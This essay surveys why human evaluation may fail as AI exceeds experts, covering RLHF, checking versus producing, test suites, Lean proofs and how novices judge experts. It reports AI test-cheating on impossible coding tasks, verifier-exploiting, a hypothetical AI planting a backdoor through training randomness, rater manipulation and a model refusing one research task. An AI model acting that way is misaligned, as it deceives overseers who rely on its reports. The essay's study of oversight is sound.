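# Why Human Evaluation Falls Short as AI Surpasses Experts, and How Non-Experts Can Oversee Stronger Systems

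## How human judgement guides AI, and the argument that it will fall short

Human evaluation means having people judge what an AI system produces. Developers rely on it to train their systems and to decide whether a finished system is good enough to release. It shaped today's chat assistants, which are large language models, or programs trained on a vast amount of writing to generate text.

Guiding AI with human judgement depends on the judge being able to recognise a good answer. Almost anyone can do this for a summary of a short news story, but a person may approve a flawed treatment plan or long proof because it reads well. Some AI safety researchers expect this to happen more often as systems improve, until approval is little evidence that an output is right. An *overseer* is the person, group or trusted model whose judgement decides whether an output counts as acceptable. A *non-expert*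 is an overseer who knows less about the task than the system does, and can even be a professor. *Ground truth* is whether the output is in fact correct or good, whatever the overseer thinks.

### Where people come in

After its first round of training, a language model only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large Llama model completing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then continued with the governor of Florida, a list of federal announcements and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through *post-training*, much of which relies on human judgement. People write demonstrations of good answers for the model to imitate. They also compare pairs of its answers and mark the better one, and developers use those comparisons to train a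 *reward model*, a second model that predicts human ratings. For tests, people write the questions and answer keys, or grade the answers by hand. The developer's staff then read the results and decide whether to release the system.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a set of models that preceded ChatGPT, with the help of 40 contractors chosen through a screening test. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts and the comparisons 33,000. A final stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers. The contractors also provided the main evaluation, preferring the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. Contractors who had supplied no training data showed much the same preference.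 This rules out the possibility that the model was fitted to the quirks of a few individuals, but not that it learned mistakes all the contractors shared. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves.

Some training does not use human raters. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which Lambert describes as the newest part of post-training, a program scores the model's output, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution or by running tests on code. People still choose the problems and write the checks. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) note in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* that both kinds of training require someone who can judge the work or design a checker for it.

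### One pass through RLHF

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Suppose someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with their blood-pressure tablets, and the model generates two replies. Reply A is short and warm, and says to go ahead because shops sell ibuprofen without a prescription. Reply B is longer, and says to ask a pharmacist first because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some of these drugs less effective. A rater reads both and clicks on A, and that click is the only human input for this pair.

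The reward model then gives each reply a score, *r*. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When replies A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is 50 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the rater's actual choice more probable. If the rater chose A, and A's score rises to 0.5 while B's falls to −0.5, the prediction becomes 73 percent. Over thousands of such pairs, the reward model learns whatever features separate the chosen replies from the rejected ones.

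Developers then train the assistant itself. It answers new prompts with no rater present, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the score is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and a model trained too hard to maximize it ends up exploiting its flaws. They can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

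The rater in this example picked the worse reply, and no later step corrects her. If other raters choose B in similar cases, her error has little effect. If most of them also prefer the reassuring answer, the reward model learns to score reassurance above caution, and the assistant becomes more reassuring.

### The argument

Stated as premises, the case against relying on human judgement is short:

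1. Training and testing favour the outputs that overseers approve.
2. Approval tracks ground truth only as far as the overseer can tell right from wrong.
3. On more and more tasks, models produce outputs past that point.
4. So on those tasks approval and ground truth come apart, and a model that does well by one may do badly by the other.

RLHF, by construction, trains a model toward what people approve of. How much of a modern model's training works this way is an empirical question, and verifiable rewards have reduced the share. The claim that approval depends on what the overseer can discern is close to true by definition, but it hides the difference between systematic and unsystematic errors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) observe in *AI safety via debate* that a model trained on human answers can still improve on them by averaging out unsystematic mistakes. The argument therefore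 depends on there being tasks where people err in the same direction, which makes those tasks *hard to supervise* and not just noisy.

The claim that models have passed the point where overseers can judge their outputs correctly is the most openly empirical of the four premises. It requires that models produce outputs the overseer would misjudge, not just that they outperform the overseer. A model can be better than a doctor at diagnosis while the doctor still spots its wrong diagnoses, because checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing one.

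The conclusion also depends on an empirical question, which is what a model learns from flawed labels. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the bad case. User satisfaction is easy to measure and usually goes along with real benefit, but a system trained hard to maximise it might keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. A milder possibility is that the model learns only some of its overseers' mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) starts from the same worry, that people will be only weak supervisors of superhuman models. In its experiments, strong models consistently outperformed the weaker models that had labelled their training data, though they fell well short of their full ability.

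### Four meanings of "better than the experts"

Claims that AI has overtaken people conflate at least four thresholds. The lowest is the typical paid rater, a contractor who compares answers for a living. The second is a specialist trained in the subject. The third is the best individual specialist. The highest is all the specialists working together, with time and tools.

A developer's options depend on which human evaluators a model outperforms. If it outperforms the usual raters, the developer can hire specialists. If it outperforms any single specialist, a group may still be able to evaluate it. Yin and colleagues argue that even the best experts know one narrow area, so none can confirm an answer that spans several fields, but each can often rule something out. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient's illness has nothing to do with the heart. Suppose each multiple-choice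 question has four options, each in a different specialist's field, and one randomly chosen specialist judges whether the option in her field is right. The developer takes the questions where the specialist rejected her option and counts how often the AI avoided that same option. If it did so 90 percent of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 percent, even though nobody supplied a correct answer. At that accuracy, the method needs nearly four times as many labels as ordinary marking for an equally precise estimate.

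Models overtook paid raters early on some tasks. By 2022, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, could pick two question-answering tests on which a language model did better than most of the participants they hired.

Comparisons between AI and doctors depend heavily on which doctors are chosen and what help they are allowed. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO solved up to 85 percent of difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while the 21 doctors in the comparison solved about 20 percent. But The Stack, in *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, pointed out that all 21 were generalists and that the rules barred them from using search engines or textbooks and from consulting colleagues. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the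 system would compare with a cardiologist on a heart case, and weaker evidence of how it would compare with a hospital team.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares AI with people closer to specialists, in the field of AI research itself. It measures skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them on eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience in the relevant area, paid them to read up on it beforehand, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results. A separate coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so programming skill didn't count. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip, and the best human attempt on each task set the standard. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, at about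 a thirtieth of the cost, though it refused one of the eight tasks. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end favours the model.

Beating the best of about three specialists doesn't show that an AI could beat every specialist, and these specialists couldn't pool their efforts or use AI. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback that a program could score, and the medical cases had known diagnoses. Nobody had to rely on their own judgement to decide whose answer was better, as overseers must when no score exists. Evidence for the highest threshold would be solutions to problems that a whole field had tried and failed to solve, which a contest against recruited experts can't provide.

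### From costly judgement to impossible judgement

The worry at first was that people could judge an AI's work soundly but lacked the time to do so often. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, its reward would reflect how happy the user would be after inspecting the room for a few hours. Because that takes too long to repeat for every training run, the robot learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt, and may sweep the mess under the rug. The paper called this problem *scalable oversight*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) greatly reduced the human time needed. Non-experts compared short clips of a system's behaviour, giving feedback on less than 1 percent of what it did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it complex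 new behaviours.

Three proposals from 2018 dealt with tasks that people might be unable to judge. Irving and colleagues distinguished tasks that a person can demonstrate, tasks that a person can only judge, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot, and tasks where a flaw is too subtle for the person to detect. Their example of the last kind was the board game Go, where nobody can assess a move by the program AlphaZero without being roughly as strong a player. Christiano and colleagues wrote of tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy and securing a large computer network. Results may settle such questions after some years, but that is far too slow for training. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, were more hopeful. They assumed that for many tasks evaluating outcomes is easier than producing them, and proposed using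 already trained systems to help the user evaluate the next ones. The other two proposals also use AI to help the human judge, through debate in Irving and colleagues' case and by splitting up questions in Christiano and colleagues'.

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, suggested a way to test such schemes before superhuman systems existed. *Sandwiching* uses a task on which a model already knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The non-experts must get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then supply the ground truth. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed this into a full experimental design and reported a first, simplified version. In the paper's illustration, people with no medical training try to make a language model give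 only sound health advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. They keep adjusting until they are satisfied, and then experts check the advice. If it is bad, the researchers revise the method and start over. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, because no experts could check the work of a truly superhuman model.

Bowman and colleagues also gave "scalable oversight" its now common meaning, the problem of overseeing systems that may be better than people at most of what a task requires. The term now also covers the methods meant to solve that problem. In July 2023, OpenAI made the argument company policy. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", and that methods such as RLHF would therefore not scale. The company gave itself four years to solve the problem and pledged a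 fifth of the computing power it had already secured.

Three years later, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading developer using these protocols in production. It also reported no known work on extending *human* oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces. Overseeing that volume is the 2016 problem of scarce human attention on a much larger scale.

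## When checking an answer is easier than producing it

The most serious objection to the argument that human oversight will fail is that people constantly judge work they could not have done themselves. If checking is generally much easier than producing, a model could outperform every specialist for years before anyone had trouble telling its good answers from its bad ones. But some questions are hard to check. A tenant who could never wire a house can tell whether the lights come on, but not whether the wiring will start a fire. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on which kind of question overseers mostly face.

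### Answers that come with their own evidence

Suppose the task is to find two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,633. A person with no better method would try dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and would succeed at the 24th, 89, which goes in 97 times. Confirming that answer takes one multiplication. The gap in effort grows with the size of the number. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of two primes with 1,000 digits each. A computer can confirm their product in a split second, but recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible.

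Computer scientists call this kind of evidence a *certificate*. The class of problems known as NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate and a quick way to check it:

$$x \text{ is a "yes" case} \iff \text{some } c \text{ exists with } |c| \le p(|x|) \text{ and } V(x,c)=1$$

Here *x* is the question, *c* is the certificate and *V* is a fast checking procedure. The polynomial *p*, a formula such as *n*², limits the certificate's length relative to the question's. If *x* is "does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 92?", then *c* is 89 and *V* is a single division. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture P ≠ NP, which says that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly.

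This is a precise case of checking being easier than solving, but NP includes only problems whose answers are quick to check, so we should expect checking to be easier there. The result applies to other work only if that work also comes with certificates. Even in NP, certificates are guaranteed only for "yes" answers. For example, one input that crashes a program proves that it has a bug, but there is generally no comparably short proof that a program has no bugs, because that is a claim about every input it could receive.

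Suppose an AI proposes a treatment plan for a patient with both heart failure and kidney disease. To check it the way she would check a factorisation, the overseer would need an exact standard for a good plan, including how to weigh a longer life against worse side effects, and evidence, short enough to read, that this plan meets it. The AI can attach its reasoning and references, and she can look up each reference, which gives her something like a partial certificate. But much of what she wants to know is negative: that no drug in the plan interacts badly with another, and that the AI hasn't overlooked a better option. The rest depends on what happens to the patient over the next few years.

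### The dispute over checking

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, gave "evaluation is easier than generation" as one of his main reasons for optimism. He drew his examples from ordinary life as much as from computer science. Football crowds know who is winning, shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build, and employers can judge their staff's performance in a small fraction of the time the work takes.

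Leike's most quantitative example is the AI conference NeurIPS, where a paper may take over 1,000 hours to write and its four reviews about 12 hours altogether. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77 percent of the time. This is weaker support than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the conference's usual rate, would still agree 62.5 percent of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the decisions were right, since two committees with the same blind spot could make the same mistakes. Leike claimed only that the principle holds for writing papers that get into NeurIPS.

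The AI researcher Jason Wei distinguishes the cases more carefully in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A Sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but testing whether it benefits people would take years. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes any competition problem easy to mark, and a good set of tests makes a program easy to check.

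From this he derives a "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Training works best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is and a machine can score and rank many solutions in seconds with little noise. If he is right, AI will improve fastest on tasks where overseers can rely on an automatic check, and the tasks that still need human judgement will have the least reliable training signal.

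Wei also says that a layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works. A layperson can see that photographs load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely or will fail under heavy traffic. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, raises a similar objection in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He expects that many of the goods he has bought for his house, such as a keyboard and a refrigerator, are worse than they could be in ways he never thought to check. In his view, buyers get the properties they can verify, and manufacturers have little reason to supply the rest.

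Wentworth thinks the checker's main difficulty is knowing what to ask. He made this point in a comment on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, the essay in which Cotra proposed sandwiching. In his example, a person asks an AI to design a fusion generator. The design works and passes every test of its power output, but it is also easy to convert into a bomb, which the person never asked about. More careful answers to the person's other questions wouldn't help, because none of them is about this risk.

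His more abstract counterexample concerns computer programs that eventually stop. Anyone can write one, yet no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, replied that a customer who can't see that a program will stop can send it back and ask for a plainer one. This works well when plain solutions exist and the supplier is honest, but less well when the supplier's programs only look as if they obviously stop, because then nothing prompts her to send them back.

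Christiano's answer to that problem is that someone else can point out the trick. He looked at winning entries from a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them. Leike similarly argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that although people miss many bugs, confirming a bug that a second model has pointed out is much easier than finding it. A confirmed bug is a certificate in the NP sense, but a report that no bugs remain is not, so the overseer still has to decide how strongly a critic's failure to find bugs suggests that there are none.

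Part of the disagreement arises because people use the same slogan for two different claims. The comparative claim is that a given person finds it easier to check a refrigerator than to build one. Wentworth's disappointment with his household goods doesn't refute this, since he would presumably have built a worse refrigerator himself. Oversight needs something closer to the absolute claim, which is that a person who checks a refrigerator will find the faults that matter. An overseer's usefulness depends on her *false positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs that she accepts as correct, and that rate can be high even when she finds checking an output easier than producing it.

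The slogan also compares how hard two tasks are for the same person, but oversight involves two parties of different ability. Leike allowed for this by saying that people with AI assistance have an advantage over "similarly smart" AI generators. It is an empirical question how much smarter the generator can get before that advantage disappears.

He named exceptions too. Signing one's name is easier than judging whether someone else's signature is genuine. Work by an adversary may also be much harder to check than honest work. For example, a malicious AI could plant a hidden behaviour in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would find nothing wrong with the code. A reviewer who suspects that code is dangerous also can't run it to see what it does, so rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

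### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Leike later sorted tasks into *crisp* and *fuzzy* by whether they have clear standards of success. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, adopts his terms. Crisp tasks have clear criteria, so success can be verified and experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

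A task can be fuzzy and still be easy to supervise. Nobody can write down an exact rule for what a bus looks like, yet people easily recognise buses in photographs. Only systematic errors make a task hard to supervise. In the table below, the last three rows are examples from Bowkis and colleagues, and the first two show that crisp tasks also vary in how hard they are to supervise.

| Task | Are there clear criteria? | Can people judge the output? |
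|---|---|---|
| Factorising 8,633 | Yes, crisp | Yes, with one multiplication |
| Proving a theorem in many pages of ordinary prose | Yes, crisp | Not reliably, because a plausible false step can slip past |
| Saying whether a photograph contains a bus | No, fuzzy | Yes, at a glance |
| Writing a readable article | No, fuzzy | Mostly, though tastes differ |
| Deciding what a research paper implies | No, fuzzy | Often not, and experts can share the same mistake |

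A whole profession can be wrong about questions like the last one. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether, despite a lack of evidence for it, so asking more physicists would not have corrected the error.

In practice, tasks don't divide neatly into these categories. The LessWrong series *Benchmarking Real Work* treats fuzziness as a matter of degree. It notes that a task can be fuzzy because the goal is unclear, or because success is hard to check even when the goal is clear. Fuzzy tasks are hard to grade, so benchmarks include few of them, and scores tend to overstate what models can do in ordinary work.

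Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, goes further in a reply to Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026). A model that writes a large program makes dozens of small judgements, such as how to organise the code, what to plot and which odd results to mention. Each judgement is fuzzy, even though the assignment as a whole looks crisp. An overseer who carefully checks only the fuzzy tasks will miss these judgements, and there are too many to double-check them all.

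Leike writes in his essay that his team at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress, and that he didn't know why. His best guess was that careful reasoning doesn't help much on the fuzzy tasks for which they had correct labels.

### Running tests

When the answer is a program, the easiest way to check it without understanding it is to run it. A programmer supplies inputs and the expected outputs, and the computer reports whether the program's outputs match. A pass guarantees correct behaviour only on those inputs and under those conditions. For example, a program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes tests for 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2028 but gets 2100 wrong.

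People must therefore judge whether the tests cover what is needed, and their judgments will differ. Alperen Keles points out in an essay on verifying software that two people asked to test the same system would be unlikely to write the same tests. Someone who didn't know the rule about century years would not think to test 2100, which is a small example of Wentworth's problem.

A model under pressure to pass tests can also try to cheat them. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, released in spring 2026, tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, but an overseer who sees only "all tests passed" can't tell whether the model solved the task or cheated.

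Tests can also reject correct answers. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of how well AI could fix real software. It gave a model the code of an open-source project and a description of a problem, then ran tests on the model's fix. It was called "Verified" because OpenAI had software developers screen the tasks in 2024 for clear descriptions and fair tests. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, as Epoch AI (2026) recounts in *SWE-bench Verified*. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require the exact wording of an error message that the description never mentioned.

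Specialists had already checked these tests for such faults. People can misjudge whether a test is fair when they read it, and their mistakes are easier to see once models submit many correct solutions that the test's author hadn't imagined. *Benchmarking Real Work* describes one of the better alternatives, asking a project's maintainers whether they would accept the AI's change. This covers qualities no test captures, such as whether the code will be easy to modify later, but it relies on human judgement again.

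### Computer-checked proof

A proof can cover every case at once. Lean, a programming language and *proof assistant* that dates from 2013, is the main tool for checking mathematical proofs by computer. A person or an AI writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, the theorem holds as written, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote the proof or whether any human could follow it.

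Early in 2026 a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used data compression library, into Lean. The AI proved that compressing any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, about a gigabyte, and then decompressing it returns the original, at any compression level. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presents this as the difference between testing and proving and says the result holds "for every possible input", but the formal statement, which de Moura showed in a later talk, includes the size limit.

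No set of tests could establish that. Yet a program that stored every file at full size, without compression, could satisfy the same theorem, which also doesn't cover speed or memory use. The AI's version passed the library's tests too, so nobody had to rely on the theorem alone. Anyone who did would have had to notice that it doesn't require the program to make files smaller.

A translation error can be as small as one missing word. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. If someone leaves out "positive" when writing it in Lean, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and Lean's kernel will correctly accept a disproof of the misstated theorem. Someone overseeing computer-checked mathematics can skip the proof, but has to read the statement and every definition it relies on.

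### Mathematics in 2026

This division of labour had its largest trial on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Mathematicians already could not personally verify every result they built on, a problem that Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck", and the release of hundreds of papers in one day made it much worse.

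Less than 24 hours later, OpenAI withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. The error was published even though a wrong sign is about as clear-cut as an error can be.

According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), around 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. We would expect this if formal checking works, but three papers are too few to show that it does. The withdrawals also don't establish an error rate for the roughly 400 manuscripts without code, since an error that surfaces within a day is likely to be among the easier ones to find.

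Lean code released with a paper may not prove the paper's main theorem. Of 290 theorems in the release that came with code, about 38, or 13 percent, had code that did not even state the main theorem of the paper, according to a passage from the same post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon. OpenAI had never said that it did. In one of these papers, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in the code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture itself. The corollary is an impressive result, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" would think Lean had checked far more than it had.

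In a December release, the check matched the question better. According to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also share its smooth structure. In six papers dated 4 December, OpenAI claims to have found exceptions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that a public build report records Lean accepting the proof of a single counterexample, while the papers state that infinitely many exist. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, so the formal proof covers the question mathematicians had been asking. For the stronger result, readers have to consult the papers.

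The checker can also be at fault. In 2026, Lean had a soundness bug, which could let it accept an invalid proof, and models trained to get past a checker may learn to exploit such flaws. According to Xena, the blog of mathematician Kevin Buzzard, Lean code is an important sign that a paper is correct but doesn't make it certain, and when an AI wrote the code, people need to run further tests first. In November, nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's release.

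Human review can miss large gaps in a proof. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its proof fills more than 10,000 pages across hundreds of articles. Daniel Gorenstein, who led much of the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete. He had been misinformed about one large case, the "quasithin" groups, for which the only proof was a long unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in *The Classification of Quasithin Groups* (2004), which is over 1,200 pages long.

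For about twenty years, the usual view was that the theorem had been proved. The theorem was true, but the proof was incomplete. That is reassuring about mathematicians' collective sense of what is true, but less so about their ability to keep track of a proof too long for one person to read. Lean would have rejected a proof with a missing case. Mathematicians also formed their consensus over years of using the theorem in other work, and a newly generated proof hasn't been tested that way.

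Some mathematicians now use Lean to check their own work. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model formally verify their own papers. Mathematicians who do this are best placed to catch a mistranslation into Lean, because they know what their theorems are supposed to mean.

Formal proof is the best support the optimists have. It can replace thousands of pages of reasoning with a statement and its definitions, which people have a realistic chance of reading correctly. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), seven leading users of such tools, welcome a large formalisation effort but warn that a hasty one would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. The proof checker's kernel checks whether a theorem follows from its definitions,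 but people still have to judge whether the definitions are the useful ones and whether the theorem was worth proving.

### Waiting for the outcome

Most work has no formal statement to prove, so the remaining way to check an answer is to act on it and see what happens. For example, a doctor gives the drug, or an investor follows the advice. Unlike proofs and tests, outcomes can directly measure what people wanted, even if nobody fully specified it in advance or understands why the answer worked.

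Judging a treatment by its outcome guarantees less than it seems to. A patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered without it. Showing that the drug caused the recovery takes a comparison group and enough cases, and people must still decide which outcomes to record. If a trial measures only blood pressure, a drug that lowers it will look good even if it damages the liver.

Repeatedly testing ideas against outcomes can correct mistakes that no amount of expert opinion would. Physicists gave up the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues credit such repeated correction for much of the progress of physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and note that it works less well in psychology, where testing is harder. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) similarly ranks research by how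 easy it is to evaluate. The easiest is work that tries to raise a single number, such as a model's score on a benchmark. Next comes ordinary science, where researchers can test predictions or check the mathematics. The hardest is conceptual work such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, where people have little besides their own reasoning to rely on.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients tests it directly, but a patient may die if it fails. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the cells may not respond as people do. In finance, the steps between these extremes are small. A developer can first train an AI on a simulated portfolio, then let it trade with real money, and finally judge it by a company's value, accepting more risk only as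 earlier results justify it. The results of even a vague task, such as writing a document on company culture, might eventually show up in profits.

Some decisions have no such series of steps. A developer can't find out whether a highly capable AI is safe by releasing it and waiting for a disaster, which is one reason safety research is so hard to check. Similarly, a government that adopts a pension reform must wait about 30 years, until the people who relied on it have retired, to learn whether the forecasts behind it were sound. A pilot scheme can show whether workers understand the new rules, but not whether the fund will still be solvent by then. The ministers have to choose now, and if they can't assess the forecasts themselves, they must decide whose to trust.

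## What a non-expert can use to judge an expert

Ministers who must choose between pension forecasts they can't assess face a problem that Plato discussed in the *Charmides* (fourth century BC; trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927). Socrates asks whether someone who knows no medicine could tell a real doctor from an impostor. That person would have to judge whether the man's claims about health and disease are true and whether his treatments are right, and Socrates concludes that only another doctor could do so. He thinks this matters greatly because people who could recognise knowledge in others could give every task to someone competent.

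In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) is almost as doubtful about what laypeople can check, but argues that trusting experts can still be rational. A patient can have good reasons to believe that her cardiologist has good reasons for a diagnosis. Her reasons are about the cardiologist's training and work, so they aren't evidence about her heart, but nobody could know much without such beliefs. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom may not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

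Hardwig says a layperson who asks the right questions might expose a few quacks, but "only the more obvious ones". If she suspects a doctor, she can ask other doctors, but then she depends on them too. If the experts disagree and she can't rank them, she should suspend judgement or admit that her choice has no rational basis. This isn't enough help for an overseer who has to accept or reject an answer.

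### One novice and two experts

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) looks for ways a novice could rank two self-described experts who contradict each other. Experts can test a colleague by comparing the colleague's answers with their own, but the novice has no opinions on the subject that she trusts enough to use. Many of the statements she hears are *esoteric*, meaning that she can't establish from her position whether they are true, but she can check the others, which are *exoteric*.

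A novice has what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification if she can follow an expert's argument, confirm its premises and see that they support the conclusion. She rarely can, because most of the premises are esoteric. Indirect argumentative justification requires less of her. Suppose one expert replies to every objection and the other replies to none. The novice can't tell whether the replies are correct, but she may infer that the first expert probably knows more, since greater knowledge would explain the difference.

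Goldman calls it a delicate matter to judge an expert by how she answers objections. Quick, smooth answers may mean that she has thought about the objections before, or just that a lawyer has coached her. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay a lot for it, as they do in court.

Goldman lists five sources of evidence a novice can use to judge two rival experts: how they argue, whether other experts agree, how "meta-experts" rate them, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before. Ratings by meta-experts include degrees and professional licences.

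Interests are often the easiest of these to look up. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits had unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A patient can find out who funded a study without understanding oncology. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for her to notice, because she has no unbiased expert to compare the others with.

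### When agreement adds nothing

It seems obvious that ten experts should count for more than one. Goldman shows that this depends on how they came to agree. Let *H* be the disputed claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two experts' endorsements of it. The weight of both endorsements together is

$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

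The last fraction compares how often the second expert agrees with the first when the first is right and when the first is wrong. Suppose the first expert endorses 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, and the novice starts at even odds. The first expert's endorsement multiplies her odds by four, which raises her confidence to 80 percent. If an equally good expert independently reaches the same view, her odds quadruple again and her confidence rises to 94 percent. But if the second expert believes whatever the first does, the last fraction is 1 and she stays at 80 percent, no matter how many more such followers agree.

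A second expert's agreement adds no evidence if they are as likely to agree when the first expert is wrong as when the first is right. This holds even if they agree only 40 percent of the time. Their opinion counts only if they had some chance of catching the first expert's mistake, for example by running a separate experiment or looking hard for flaws in the first expert's reasons. Suppose a novice is 80 percent confident that the first expert is right, and the second expert agrees 95 percent of the time when the first is right and 80 percent of the time when the first is wrong. The second expert's agreement then raises the novice's confidence only to 83 percent.

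Even so, courts have relied heavily on agreement among experts. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test for scientific testimony in American courts was whether the method behind it had gained general acceptance in its field. Judges still consider general acceptance, along with other criteria.

### Checking the record

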